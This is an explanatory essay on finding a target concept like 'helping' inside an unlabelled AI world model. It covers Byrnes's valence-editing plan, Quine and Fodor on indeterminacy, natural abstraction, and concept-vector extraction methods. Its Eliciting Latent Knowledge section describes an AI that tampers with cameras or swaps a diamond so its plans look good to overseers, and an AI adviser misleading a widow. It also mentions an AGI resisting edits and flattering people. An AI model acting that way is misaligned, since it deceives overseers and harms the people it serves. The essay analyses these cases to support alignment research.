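# Locating a target concept in an unsupervised world model by evoking it

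## The problem of finding one concept in an unlabelled world model

A system that learns to predict the world develops internal patterns that correspond to things in the world. If its experience contains enough human life, one of those patterns will very likely correspond to people helping one another, because without it the system would predict human behaviour badly. The pattern is unlabelled, so a designer who wants to build a motivation out of "helping humans" has to find it first.

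One way to find the concept is to evoke it. The designer gives the system input or instructions that should make the concept active, records which internal units respond, and treats that pattern as a candidate for the concept. It is hard to tell whether the pattern stands for the concept or for something that accompanies it. Helping tends to occur together with thanks, smiles and the word "help", so a recording made during an episode of helping picks up all of these at once.

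Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposed a plan of this kind in 2023 for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn within its own lifetime using algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes expects it to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning. A world model, learned by prediction without labels, represents what is in the world and what will happen. A value function assigns a value to whatever the world model currently represents, which Byrnes calls a "thought". The value function learns from a reward function written by the programmers.

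### Why a programmer cannot write the rule in advance

The reward function is ordinary code, so programmers can put anything they like in it. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the human brain's equivalent is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that it includes rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". Such rules are easy to write because the relevant signal arrives by a known route. For example, a circuit that rewards sugar needs only a connection to the taste receptors.

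No receptor detects helping. A programmer could type "reward helping humans", but the line would refer to a pattern that does not exist when the program starts. The pattern forms during learning, and its location depends on the random starting state and the order of experience. Two copies of the same program could store it in quite different places, so the programmer cannot specify its location in advance.

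Researchers dispute how far this applies to real brains. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns its contents from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that evolution equips the cortex with innate modules. If they are right, programmers might hope to copy evolution and build some concepts in by hand. Byrnes doubts that this project even makes sense. He thinks that listing the concepts is easier than connecting each one to the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, and that those connections have to come from learning.

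Another way out would be to wait until learning has finished and then read the whole world model. Byrnes gives four reasons not to count on that:

- Some entries may defy description, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses.
- Careful study of one entry does not scale to millions of them.
- The system keeps learning while it runs, so yesterday's reading goes out of date.
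- A developer who keeps stopping the system to re-read it will lose to a competitor who does not.

Searching for a single concept is appealing largely because it avoids most of the second problem, since the designer doesn't have to interpret the rest of the world model. The other three problems remain, though the first is milder for helping than for a salesperson's instincts, because people already have a word for helping and can recognise cases of it.

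### Valence, and the plan built on it

Finding the pattern would be of little use without a way to connect it to behaviour, which in Byrnes's account is valence. *Valence & Normativity* describes valence as a function that takes a thought and returns a single number. If the thought is a plan and the number is positive, the thought stays in place and the plan probably goes ahead. If the number is negative, the system drops the thought and produces another.

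Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly additive over its parts. For example, the valence of "I will carry this man's suitcase up the stairs" would be something like a weighted average of the valences of helping, suitcases, climbing stairs and so on, with weights that depend on which aspect has the system's attention. A concept such as helping can therefore have its own valence, even though it is neither a plan nor a state of the world. A high valence on helping raises the valence of every thought that includes it.

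Under this plan, the developers first let the system learn, perhaps by passive prediction alone, until its world model contains the concept they want. Byrnes's example is "human flourishing". A system that has taken in a lot of human language must have some concept behind that phrase, or it could not understand people who use it. The developers then find the activity that goes with the phrase. Finally, they edit the value function to give this activity a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. From then on, the system favours plans in proportion to how strongly they activate "human flourishing".

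The edit must come after the system understands the concept but before it becomes able and willing to resist, and Byrnes can only hope that such a gap exists. Setting every other valence to zero could also leave the system incompetent, since recharging its battery, for example, would no longer have any immediate value to it. He suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while useful habits acquire new valence from their contribution to the chosen concept.

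The additive rule is only an approximation. The thought "I will stop people from helping" also contains the concept of helping, so a simple sum would rate it too highly. Byrnes rewrote his treatment of such cases in June 2026. He now says that the brain's learned guess at a thought's valence is roughly linear, and that innate drives can override the guess. This may explain how a person can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat while disliking the enemy. He says he has not settled the details. Errors in this guess matter more for the AGI than for the person, because a system that runs on one edited concept would have few innate drives to override it.

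Byrnes also describes a related device, the thought assessor, a learned function that scores the current thought on one quality. Valence is the most important case. Other assessors could track qualities that programmers choose, such as "this thought involves me being helpful", and would learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance in videos. Byrnes has suggested one assessor for every word in the dictionary, some 30,000, purely so that programmers could monitor what the system is thinking about. As with a recorded pattern, an assessor for helpfulness might score helping or something that went along with helping in the examples.

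### The phrase in the video

Byrnes describes a simple way to find the concept, which is to show the system videos and note which neurons are active when a character says the words "human flourishing".

He acknowledges that the active neurons might represent human flourishing, but might equally represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or a person saying those words in an online video. All of these are present at the same moment, so the recording cannot separate them. The mistake would be serious, because a system that puts high valence on people saying the phrase would have a reason to get them to say it often, but no particular reason to help anyone flourish.

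Byrnes concedes that this is a potential failure mode. He replies that the recording yields only a candidate, which developers should confirm through further interpretability work before making the edit. They could study when those neurons are active and trace what they connect to. He adds that the system must also learn to treat the real world as real and videos as mere videos, which might require some training in a robot body.

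This reply is reasonable, but it makes the plan's success depend mostly on checking the candidates, which is harder than the recording and which Byrnes barely describes. He does not say which tests would confirm a candidate, how many it should pass, or what the developers should do if two candidates pass them all.

Byrnes still chose the phrase "human flourishing" deliberately, because flourishing shows up in plausible, concrete situations that the system can match against. He contrasts it with "coherent extrapolated volition", a philosopher's notion of what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He says he could not tell whether a given scenario matched that notion well, and he doubts that a system could either. "Helping humans" is closer to "human flourishing" in this respect, since ordinary life has countless visible instances of it. But it brings a complication that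 "human flourishing" avoids, because a designer may want the system to value its own helping, which no video of other people can show.

### What Byrnes thinks of the plan in 2026

Byrnes presented the plan only as the least bad he knew of, and his confidence in it has since fallen. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he distinguishes two routes to a well-motivated AGI. The first picks a desire and installs it directly, as in the plan above. The second uses the reward function to give the system something modelled on human social instincts, in the hope that decent motives will develop from them. He thought both had severe problems. His main worry about direct installation was that the concept may shift after the edit as the system keeps learning. He was also uneasy that it would produce a mind with motives unlike those of any person or animal.

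By July 2026, he favoured the second route. He devotes *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* to it and says he is "much more pessimistic" about the other. He also says he does not know how to take a complicated target described in natural language, such as what an idealised version of humanity would want, and install it as the motive of a brain-like AGI. The targets he can imagine installing are simple unitary concepts, concrete things, things an immediate signal can verify, or things tied to people's feelings.

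This narrows what evoking could achieve. "Helping humans" may be simple enough to be stored as a single pattern, but "helping humans in the ways they would endorse on reflection" probably is not. The system would assemble that chain of ideas as needed, so there may be no single stored pattern to find. Byrnes also fears that an AGI that models itself on the ordinary idea of a helpful person will flatter people when it should press an unwelcome disagreement. If he is right, the ordinary concept would be a poor target even if a designer located it perfectly.

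The second route also requires searching for concepts. For human-like social drives to work, some part of the system outside the world model has to detect when the world model represents a person as pleased, hurt or ashamed. This requires labelled concepts of human emotions. Byrnes considers three ways to get them: give the AGI emotions of its own and let it learn to recognise them, build the concepts in by hand, or let the AGI watch people and have programmers find and label the concepts that form. He leans towards the last. Although he has lost faith in installing "human flourishing", his preferred approach still includes searching for particular concepts in an unlabelled world model, so the method deserves study whichever route turns out better.

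### Activations, directions and projections

To record a pattern and compare it with others, a designer needs to put it in numbers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer of a network, or a group of neurons, holds at one moment. A *direction* is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron, scaled by convention so that their squares sum to one. The *projection* of an activation on a direction is the score obtained by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A high score means that the candidate concept is strongly active.

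The simplest way to get a direction from recordings is the *difference in means*, which is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average activation on comparison examples.

Three invented neurons are enough to show how this works, and how it fails. Suppose that neuron 1 follows helping, neuron 2 follows the presence of people, and neuron 3 follows the spoken word "help". The designer knows none of this and sees only the numbers. Two scenes of helping give the activations (4, 3, 5) and (6, 3, 3), with an average of (5, 3, 4). Two comparison scenes give (0, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 1), with an average of (1, 3, 1). The difference is

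(5, 3, 4) − (1, 3, 1) = (4, 0, 3).

The squares of these numbers sum to 25, so the difference has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). The projection of the first scene is 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. The table gives the scores for all four scenes and for two new ones.

| Scene | Used to find the direction? | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man carries a suitcase for a stranger who asked for help | Yes, as helping | (4, 3, 5) | 6.2 |
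| A nurse steadies a patient who called for help | Yes, as helping | (6, 3, 3) | 6.6 |
| Several people wait for a bus | Yes, as comparison | (0, 4, 1) | 0.6 |
| A couple eats lunch | Yes, as comparison | (2, 2, 1) | 2.2 |
| A man silently clears a neighbour's snow | No | (5, 3, 0) | 4.0 |
| An actor reads the word "help" from a script | No | (1, 2, 6) | 4.4 |

The direction separates the original four scenes well, with both helping scenes scoring above 6 and both comparisons below 2.5. A cut-off halfway between the two group averages would be 3.9. But the actor, who helps nobody, scores 4.4, which is higher than the man with the shovel and enough to be classified as helping. The subtraction kept the word "help" because it occurred in both helping scenes and in neither comparison. It removed the presence of people because that was equally strong, on average, in both groups.

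Under Byrnes's additive picture, the error would directly affect the system's motives. If the developers add ten times each thought's projection on this direction to its valence, the thought of the silent favour gains 40 and the thought of the actor reading his line gains 44. The system would then have slightly more reason to arrange for the actor to read his line than for someone to do the silent favour. Two further questions arise only once somebody has found the right concept: what a capable planner does when it pursues that concept to extremes, and what happens to the concept as the system keeps learning.

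The designer therefore has three tasks. The first is to *evoke* the concept with inputs or instructions that make it active. The second is to *read out* a candidate from the activations, by a difference in means or some other method. The third is to *check* that the candidate is the target concept and not one of its correlates. Researchers have no brain-like AGI to experiment on, so they have studied all three tasks in other systems, mainly language and image models and, to a lesser extent, the human brain.

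## What makes a pattern the intended concept and not a correlate

To check a candidate pattern, a designer first needs a standard to check it against. For a pattern to stand for helping, three things have to be true of it:

- *Coverage*: over the ordinary run of cases, the pattern is active when somebody is helping and quiet when nobody is.
- *Use*: the system relies on the pattern in its own reasoning, for instance to predict what the helper and the recipient will do next.
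- *Separation*: where helping parts from something that usually goes with it, the pattern stays with helping.

The direction in the three-neuron example had coverage but failed on separation, because it rated the actor's line above the silent favour. A pattern can also track helping perfectly and still fail on use, because a network can carry information that no later stage uses. A motive attached to such a pattern might have little to do with how the system works out the consequences of a plan.

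Philosophers have proposed similar standards for language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property on some input. Harding includes the last condition because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. She imagines that the language model BERT rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has a state that stands for "verb" and can enter that state wrongly. Likewise, a pattern for helping should activate mistakenly when a skilled fraud deceives the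 system.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a state inside a language model counts as a belief. Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each a matter of degree. Accuracy corresponds to coverage. For the concept of helping, coherence would mean that "Ana helped Ben" and "Ben got help from Ana" score about the same. Uniformity would mean that the same method of reading the pattern works whether the help is nursing, lending money or giving directions.

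Herrmann and Levinstein's evidence that coverage is not enough comes from probes for truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that identified true statements from a language model's activations with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included affirmative ones like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France." On a set of common facts, adding negations cut the accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix this. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth only in affirmative statements.

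### Rivals to helping, and cases that separate them

Helping has many correlates that could be confused with it, as affirmative phrasing was with truth. The table lists six, each with an example of helping without the correlate and an example of the correlate without helping.

| Rival | Helping without the rival | The rival without helping |
|---|---|---|
| The word "help" | A passer-by catches a falling child, and nobody speaks | A shop window carries the sign "Help wanted" |
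| A fictional depiction | A lifeguard pulls out a swimmer on an empty beach | Actors play a rescue in a studio tank |
| The recipient's thanks | A mechanic fixes a fault the owner never knew about | A customer thanks a salesman for a policy that will never pay out |
| Human approval | A doctor treats an outcast, and the village condemns her for it | Donors applaud a charity whose wells have run dry |
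| Obedience | A nurse refuses a patient's demand for a dangerous dose | A clerk shreds a family's asylum file on his manager's orders |
| A pleasant tone | A paramedic shouts at a man while dragging him from a burning car | Friends laugh over dinner on a warm evening |

Both kinds of case are necessary. A pattern for "helping that earns thanks" would correctly not respond to the salesman, who is thanked without helping. Only the mechanic, who helps without being thanked, would reveal the error. The salesman is needed to rule out a pattern for "helping or being thanked", which would correctly respond to the mechanic. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, makes the same distinction about a mental symbol for cats, separating the problem that some things that are not cats trigger the symbol from the problem that some cats don't.

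Thanks is a special case because it is evidence of helping. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a fly that lives near rabbits. Someone who sees the fly beside a half-hidden animal may rightly conclude that the animal is a rabbit. Similarly, a system that detects one stranger thanking another may correctly infer that somebody helped. Some activity in response to thanks therefore does not count against a candidate. The useful test is a case in which someone gives thanks but the system has evidence that nobody helped, such as the text of a customer's policy showing that it will never pay out.

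Fiction raises a different difficulty, because people understand a rescue in a film with the same concept they would use on a beach. A pattern for helping *should* therefore be active in both cases, and the difference between them should be represented elsewhere in the world model, in whatever marks the film as invented. The example of the lifeguard on the empty beach exposes a pattern that responds only to staged rescues. But even with a good pattern for helping, a system could still want to stage rescues unless its motives also take account of what is real.

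### Why examples alone do not settle the matter

A designer who has such a table can use it to test a candidate pattern. The examples that evoked the candidate cannot be used to test it, and the argument for this has three premises.

1. Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept.
2. A readout returns whatever separates the examples from the comparisons.
3. Nothing in the procedure except the examples ties the result to helping.

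It follows that the procedure leaves open whether the pattern stands for helping or for some other concept that fits the same examples.

Quine's best-known case supports premise 1. A linguist translates an unknown language without an interpreter, and finds that its speakers assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. These occasions fit the obvious translation, "rabbit", but they also fit "brief stage of a rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" and the single scattered object that consists of all rabbits. More pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but he would first have to know which expression means "same", and Quine argues that the linguist could adjust his translation of that expression to fit any of the alternatives.

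A designer might reasonably ignore such rivals, since nobody can produce a rabbit without producing rabbit stages. They matter only when the system compares amounts. For example, a system that ranks plans by how much helping they contain would rank carrying the suitcase slowly above carrying it quickly if it measured helping in minutes, but not if it counted acts of helping.

Another of Quine's examples is closer to the designer's difficulty. An American five-cent coin had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so every Indian nickel was also a buffalo nickel. A novice who had only seen the two together would still distinguish them if handed a coin with the Indian's head and a different back. If no such coin existed, someone could make one with what Quine calls "a little felony". Similarly, even if thanks accompany helping in every recording a designer owns, she can stage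 a scene in which one occurs without the other.

The three invented neurons illustrate premise 2. The neuron for helping and the neuron for the word "help" would each sort the four original scenes correctly, so we can't tell from those scenes which neuron to trust. The two disagree only about the silent favour and the actor's line.

In a realistic system, far more weightings fit the recorded scenes. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers and the designer records 200 scenes. Each scene places one condition on the 4,000 weights, so the weights can still vary along at least 3,800 dimensions without changing any scene's score. A difference in means selects one weighting by arithmetic that does not test whether the weighting tracks helping. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations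 between a model's activations and a property under study grows with the model's size.

Premise 3 is the natural one to deny, perhaps on the grounds that the pattern stands for helping because real helping causes it. Fodor showed in 1984 that this is too simple, because of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the disjunction problem. If dogs and blows to the head both cause a certain mental state, a causal theory must explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". The designer faces the same problem when the pattern responds to a skilled fraud. The system may be wrong about helping, or it may be right about "helping or a convincing imitation". The record of what caused the pattern is the same in both cases, so it can't settle which concept the pattern stands for.

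A related difficulty is the qua problem, named after the Latin word for "as". When a nurse steadies a patient, the event that causes the pattern is an example of helping, but also of a nurse working, one person touching another, and someone preventing an accident. Causation does not determine which of these the pattern represents the event *as*. The same problem arises for the different steps in the causal chain. Landau and Keren ask why a state caused by a dog should represent the dog and not the light reflected from it or the image on the retina.

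Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, was that mistaken causes depend on the correct one. Imitations of helping activate the pattern only because genuine helping does. If genuine helping stopped activating the pattern, imitations would stop too, but genuine helping could still activate it if imitations did not. This is a plausible account of what a mistake is, but it is hard for a designer to apply because it depends on what would happen if the system's causal connections were different. It could also imply that the pattern represents descriptions of helping rather than helping itself, since a system trained mainly on text might have encountered helping only through descriptions, and the pattern might depend more on those.

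Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In classical versions of this view, functions come from evolution, which excludes AI systems. Landau and Keren therefore find more promise in the work of Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning can create functions too, and they emphasize the later processing that uses a state. A designer can therefore check which predictions the pattern feeds into. If it helps predict whether the patient stays on his feet, it is doing what a concept of helping should do, but if it only helps predict what people will say next, it probably represents only the word.

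*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks (2025)* hypothesizes that relations among a system's internal states might also help narrow down which concept a pattern represents. Byrnes suggests looking for similar evidence by tracing what the candidate neurons connect to. But helping and helping-that-people-approve-of have nearly the same connections, so this method should rule out very different concepts much sooner than similar ones.

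### Whether the model holds only a few candidates

Premise 1 counts every concept that fits the examples, including absurd ones such as "helping until 2030 and sneezing afterwards". There is no reason to expect a world model to contain such a concept. If it holds a modest number of compact concepts, the examples may fit only one of them. Quine was aware of this solution. His linguist chooses "rabbit" by assuming that the speakers are enough like himself to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

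The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has tried to justify this kind of assumption. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, certain concepts are useful to any system that has to predict the world, so very different systems should arrive at many of the same ones. Byrnes has expressed doubts. He took Wentworth to be starting from objects with definite places in three-dimensional space, and objected that many of the things people care about, such as "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" and "daytime", are not like that.

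Wentworth replied that a natural concept needs no location. In his view, a concept is natural because the relevant information turns up in many places at once. Someone who measures bright light outside his house can be confident that it is also bright outside his office and in the rest of the area. "Daytime" is the hidden variable that all these measurements share. He also expects AI systems to form concepts that humans lack but could learn, much as a person raised in a desert could learn what snow is.

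This answers the objection about daytime. Honesty looks harder, since a successful lie may leave few traces, and Wentworth did not work through it in the exchange. Helping seems to fall between daytime and honesty in difficulty. It usually shows up in the recipient's improved situation, the time the helper gave up and the accounts of witnesses, and a system that inferred one cause for all of these would predict each of them better.

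Experiments on existing models give the hypothesis limited support. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues found that as language and image models grow, they agree more about which inputs are similar. They concluded that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality. Landau and Keren object that this agreement does not show what any particular state represents. They also report that many of the effects disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the chance agreement that larger models produce, though modest agreement on local structure remained.

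Even if Wentworth's hypothesis is right, it mostly rules out rivals that nobody was worried about, such as "helping until 2030". But all six rivals in the table are compact concepts with ordinary names, and evidence of thanks and approval appears in at least as many places as evidence of helping. We should expect a system that predicts people well to have all six.

### Whether varied cases can eliminate the rest

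A designer can name the remaining rivals, so she can try to vary the cases until each one fails in at least one case. If we set fiction aside and treat helping and the other five rivals as features that a scene either has or lacks, there are 2⁶ = 64 kinds of scene. In principle, two of them are enough to make all five rivals fail.

One scene shows helping with none of the five rivals. On a freezing night, a woman grits her neighbour's steps unasked and unseen, although he has told her to keep off his property. In the morning he walks down them safely without knowing why. The other scene has all five rivals but no helping. A patient says "Help me" and asks for his pills. A cheerful attendant hands them over, the patient thanks her, and his family praise her, but the pills are chalk, and the system represents them as chalk.

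Suppose a candidate's score is a weighted sum of the six features, no weight is negative, and the candidate classifies both scenes correctly. The first scene shows that the weight on helping alone exceeds the cut-off, and the second shows that the other five weights together fall short of it. The candidate must therefore classify the other 62 scenes correctly too, because every scene with helping scores above the cut-off and every scene without it scores below.

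Real systems will be messier. Features come in degrees, and some weights may be negative, for instance if an unpleasant tone suppresses the pattern. The scenes are also open to dispute. As a designer removes more of the features that usually accompany helping, people become less sure that the scene still shows helping. The neighbour had told the woman to keep away, for example, and some people would call what she did meddling.

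The calculation also covers only the rivals that someone has listed. Herrmann and Levinstein run into this limit with truth. A test set has to consist of settled, uncontroversial claims, so the true statements in it also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. Removing these other properties is harder than adding negations, because it requires true statements that are obscure or disputed, which a designer cannot safely label. Requiring consistency does not exclude these properties either, since what most Westerners believe is roughly as consistent as what is true. They make this point against contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores.

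### A rival that agrees with every human label

Labelled cases cannot rule out one rival to the intended concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, introduces this rival with a story about an AI that operates the machinery of a vault guarding a diamond. The AI includes a predictor, which works out what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and it carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swapped the diamond for a fake, or tampered with the camera, would look good too. Yet the predictor must somehow register the tampering, or it could not predict the video. The goal is to train another component, a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

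The obvious method, training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label confidently, cannot distinguish between two quite different reporters. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of where the diamond is into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that. Both give the same answer wherever people can label a case correctly, so the training data cannot favour the translator. If some labels are mistaken, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

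The corresponding rival to helping is "what a person who saw the evidence would call helping". An AI adviser might move a widow's savings into a fund that every auditor admires but that will be empty in ten years. The adviser would not be helping her, but a person who saw the evidence would say it was. This resembles the case of the donors and their dry wells, except that here the designer is fooled too.

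The two replies to the indeterminacy argument, natural abstraction and varied cases, don't rule out the rival concept of what people would call helping. A system that predicts people would very likely form a compact version of this concept, so natural abstraction would provide it along with the target. Varied cases eliminate a rival only when someone can label which cases are helping, and this rival fits whatever labels that person gives.

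Christiano and colleagues look for better sources of labels. They imagine a human operator who runs the vault and tries to fool human observers by exploiting one of a hundred software flaws. The operator knows what happened, so her labels rule out a reporter that simulates an observer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful human who checks for all hundred flaws. They then suppose that AI assistants teach people far more about the world. The correlate is then a better-informed person's judgement, which still differs from the truth when a plan exploits something that even this person doesn't understand, and nobody could label that case.

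The report uses a worst-case standard, rejecting a method if there is even one coherent story in which it fails, however unlikely. It therefore does not show that a search for helping would *probably* find the human simulator. Evoking also differs from the report's set-up because it looks for an existing pattern and trains no reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2023)*, a later paper by researchers at EleutherAI and the University of Washington, is closer to evoking because it reframes the aim as finding activation patterns that point to the truth even when the system's output is false. A direction in the activations is too simple to simulate a person by itself. It could match what people would call helping, rather than helping itself, only if the system already had a pattern for that, but a system with a good model of people probably does.

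A designer may be able to tell the two apart without labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a pair of worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both. To test a candidate direction for helping, a designer could compare two plans that would leave people with exactly the same evidence but differ, in the system's world model, in whether anyone benefits. An unchanged score would be strong evidence against the candidate. A changed score would be weaker evidence for it, because the direction might be responding to the deception or to any other difference between the plans. Such pairs are also hard to find, except in staged cases where the designer knows the outcome and hides it from everyone else.

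### If the concept is not there as one unit

Everything so far assumes that the system stores helping as a single pattern. A readout cannot confirm this, because a difference in means produces a direction whenever the two averages differ, even if no single state in the system corresponds to what the designer had in mind.

The world model might represent different kinds of helping separately, without a single representation that covers them all. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth in language models seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One explanation they consider is that the models track the truth of various types of statement without having a unified truth feature. Herrmann and Levinstein cite this finding as weak evidence against uniformity. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues more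 generally that a network may use several kinds of internal carrier and several formats at once.

If helping were split up like this, a direction recorded from scenes of people carrying things might cover only physical assistance. A system that valued that direction would have no particular reason to teach anyone or lend them money. The designer could record each domain separately and combine the results, as long as she thought of all the domains. A direction that works well in the domain it came from and poorly in others would be a warning sign.

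A single score could also be the wrong format for the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy (2025)* reports David Chalmers's point that loose talk of "features" obscures the differences between representing an object, a property and a relation. Helping is a relation between a helper and someone helped. A score for whether helping is happening leaves out who is helping whom, and a system might store that information in a form that no single direction captures.

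The concept might also be missing from the model. Christiano and colleagues consider but reject letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, because that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". One of their examples is an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what individual people believe or prefer. Such an AI would have little use for the concept of helping, which depends on what individuals need or want. Christiano and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to have a radically different physics, and worry more about messy mismatches that are hard to describe neatly.

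A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal to infer a person's values from an AI's world model, raised the same worry. The commenter suggested a method very like evoking, in which we see what becomes active when the AI talks to the person or watches footage of them, and point at that. The commenter then asked whether a superintelligent system might stop modeling the person as an agent with preferences and use a superior representation instead.

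A system without a concept of helping would still have to predict people who talk about helping. Evoking would therefore still find a pattern, most likely one for what people call helping. The system would use that pattern whenever it predicted human speech, and the pattern would match the label in every case that a person could label correctly.

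## Evoking the concept by having the model imagine examples

Because a language model responds to requests, a designer can ask it to invent scenes of helping and scenes of other things, instead of waiting for a helpful scene to turn up in a video. She then records the model's activations on both sets and takes the difference between the mean activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to find patterns for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They note that a similar method could extract many other kinds of concept.

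### Prompts that name the concept

In earlier work, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) asked for the concept more directly. Their method, *representation engineering*, looks for concepts in the joint activity of many neurons. They used a template to ask a language model to consider the amount of a concept, such as honesty, in a passage, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. From many such recordings, they computed the direction along which activations for passages with more and less of the concept differed most. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) adapted the approach to jealousy in eight open models but used a difference in means. They argue that the direction of greatest variation can reflect vocabulary or sentence structure more than the concept.

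The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this effect for directions meant to show whether a language model detects that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 combinations, using the same tasks each time. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while directions from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

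Collecting more tasks would therefore only have measured the effect of one wording more precisely. A designer who asks for "a person helping" should also ask for "someone doing a favour" and "someone making a stranger's day easier", and keep the part that the resulting directions share. That part accounted for 27% of the variance in Noël's experiment.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated a related procedure for personality traits and called the results *persona vectors*. A researcher names and briefly describes a trait, such as sycophancy. One language model writes some instructions that call for the trait and others that forbid it, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers. Because the model acts out the trait, using this method for helpfulness would find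 a pattern for the model itself being helpful, which may differ from its pattern for helping in general.

### The story recipe, step by step

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model describe other people instead. Each step of their method removes something that a designer could mistake for the emotion.

1. *Stories on shared topics.* For each of the 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Because every emotion has the same topics, the fences appear in the average for "angry" and in the average for "calm", and subtraction removes them.
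2. *No naming.* The prompt told the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. It had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. This keeps the word itself out of the recordings.
3. *Averaging from the 50th token.* A token is a word or a piece of one. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, since the opening of a story may not yet show what the character feels. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which applies the recipe to a Llama model, gives a different reason for this step: it reduces the influence of the prompt's formatting.
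4. *Subtracting the mean over all emotions.* This removes whatever the stories have in common, including that they are fiction, that Claude wrote them and that the main character feels something.
5. *Projecting out neutral text.* The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded the model on emotionless dialogues and computed the principal components, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components to account for 50% of the variance and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them.

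In symbols, let μₑ be the average activation for emotion *e*, μ̄ the average over all emotions, and p₁ to p_K the principal components of the neutral text, each of length one. Then

vₑ = μₑ − μ̄, and the final vector is vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ,

where vₑ · pₖ is the projection of vₑ on the component pₖ.

The neutral-text step seems to matter least. Sofroniew and colleagues say that it reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings hold without it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested the step on two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. It made the directions better at recognising emotions, but did not consistently improve predictions of whether a text was positive or negative.

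The choice of layer matters more. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When a user writes that they are *not* feeling an emotion, the early layers represent that emotion about as strongly as when the user says they are feeling it, while in the late layers the representation drops to nearly zero. If a designer recorded the concept of helping from an early layer, it might also activate on "nobody helped him".

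The two-thirds rule does not hold for every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction on two open models and compared each layer's vectors with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. In Apertus-8B, the agreement appeared only in the second half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked before the middle and then collapsed.

### What the reading tests rule out

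A vector might fit only the 1,200 stories that produced it. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model over large collections of other documents, including web text and chat logs, and looked at the passages where each vector was most active. These passages illustrated the right emotions. Another of their probes, trained to recognise emotions that a speaker feels but may not express, failed the same test. It did much better than chance on dialogues like those in its training set, but in ordinary documents, the passages where it was most active had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training data.

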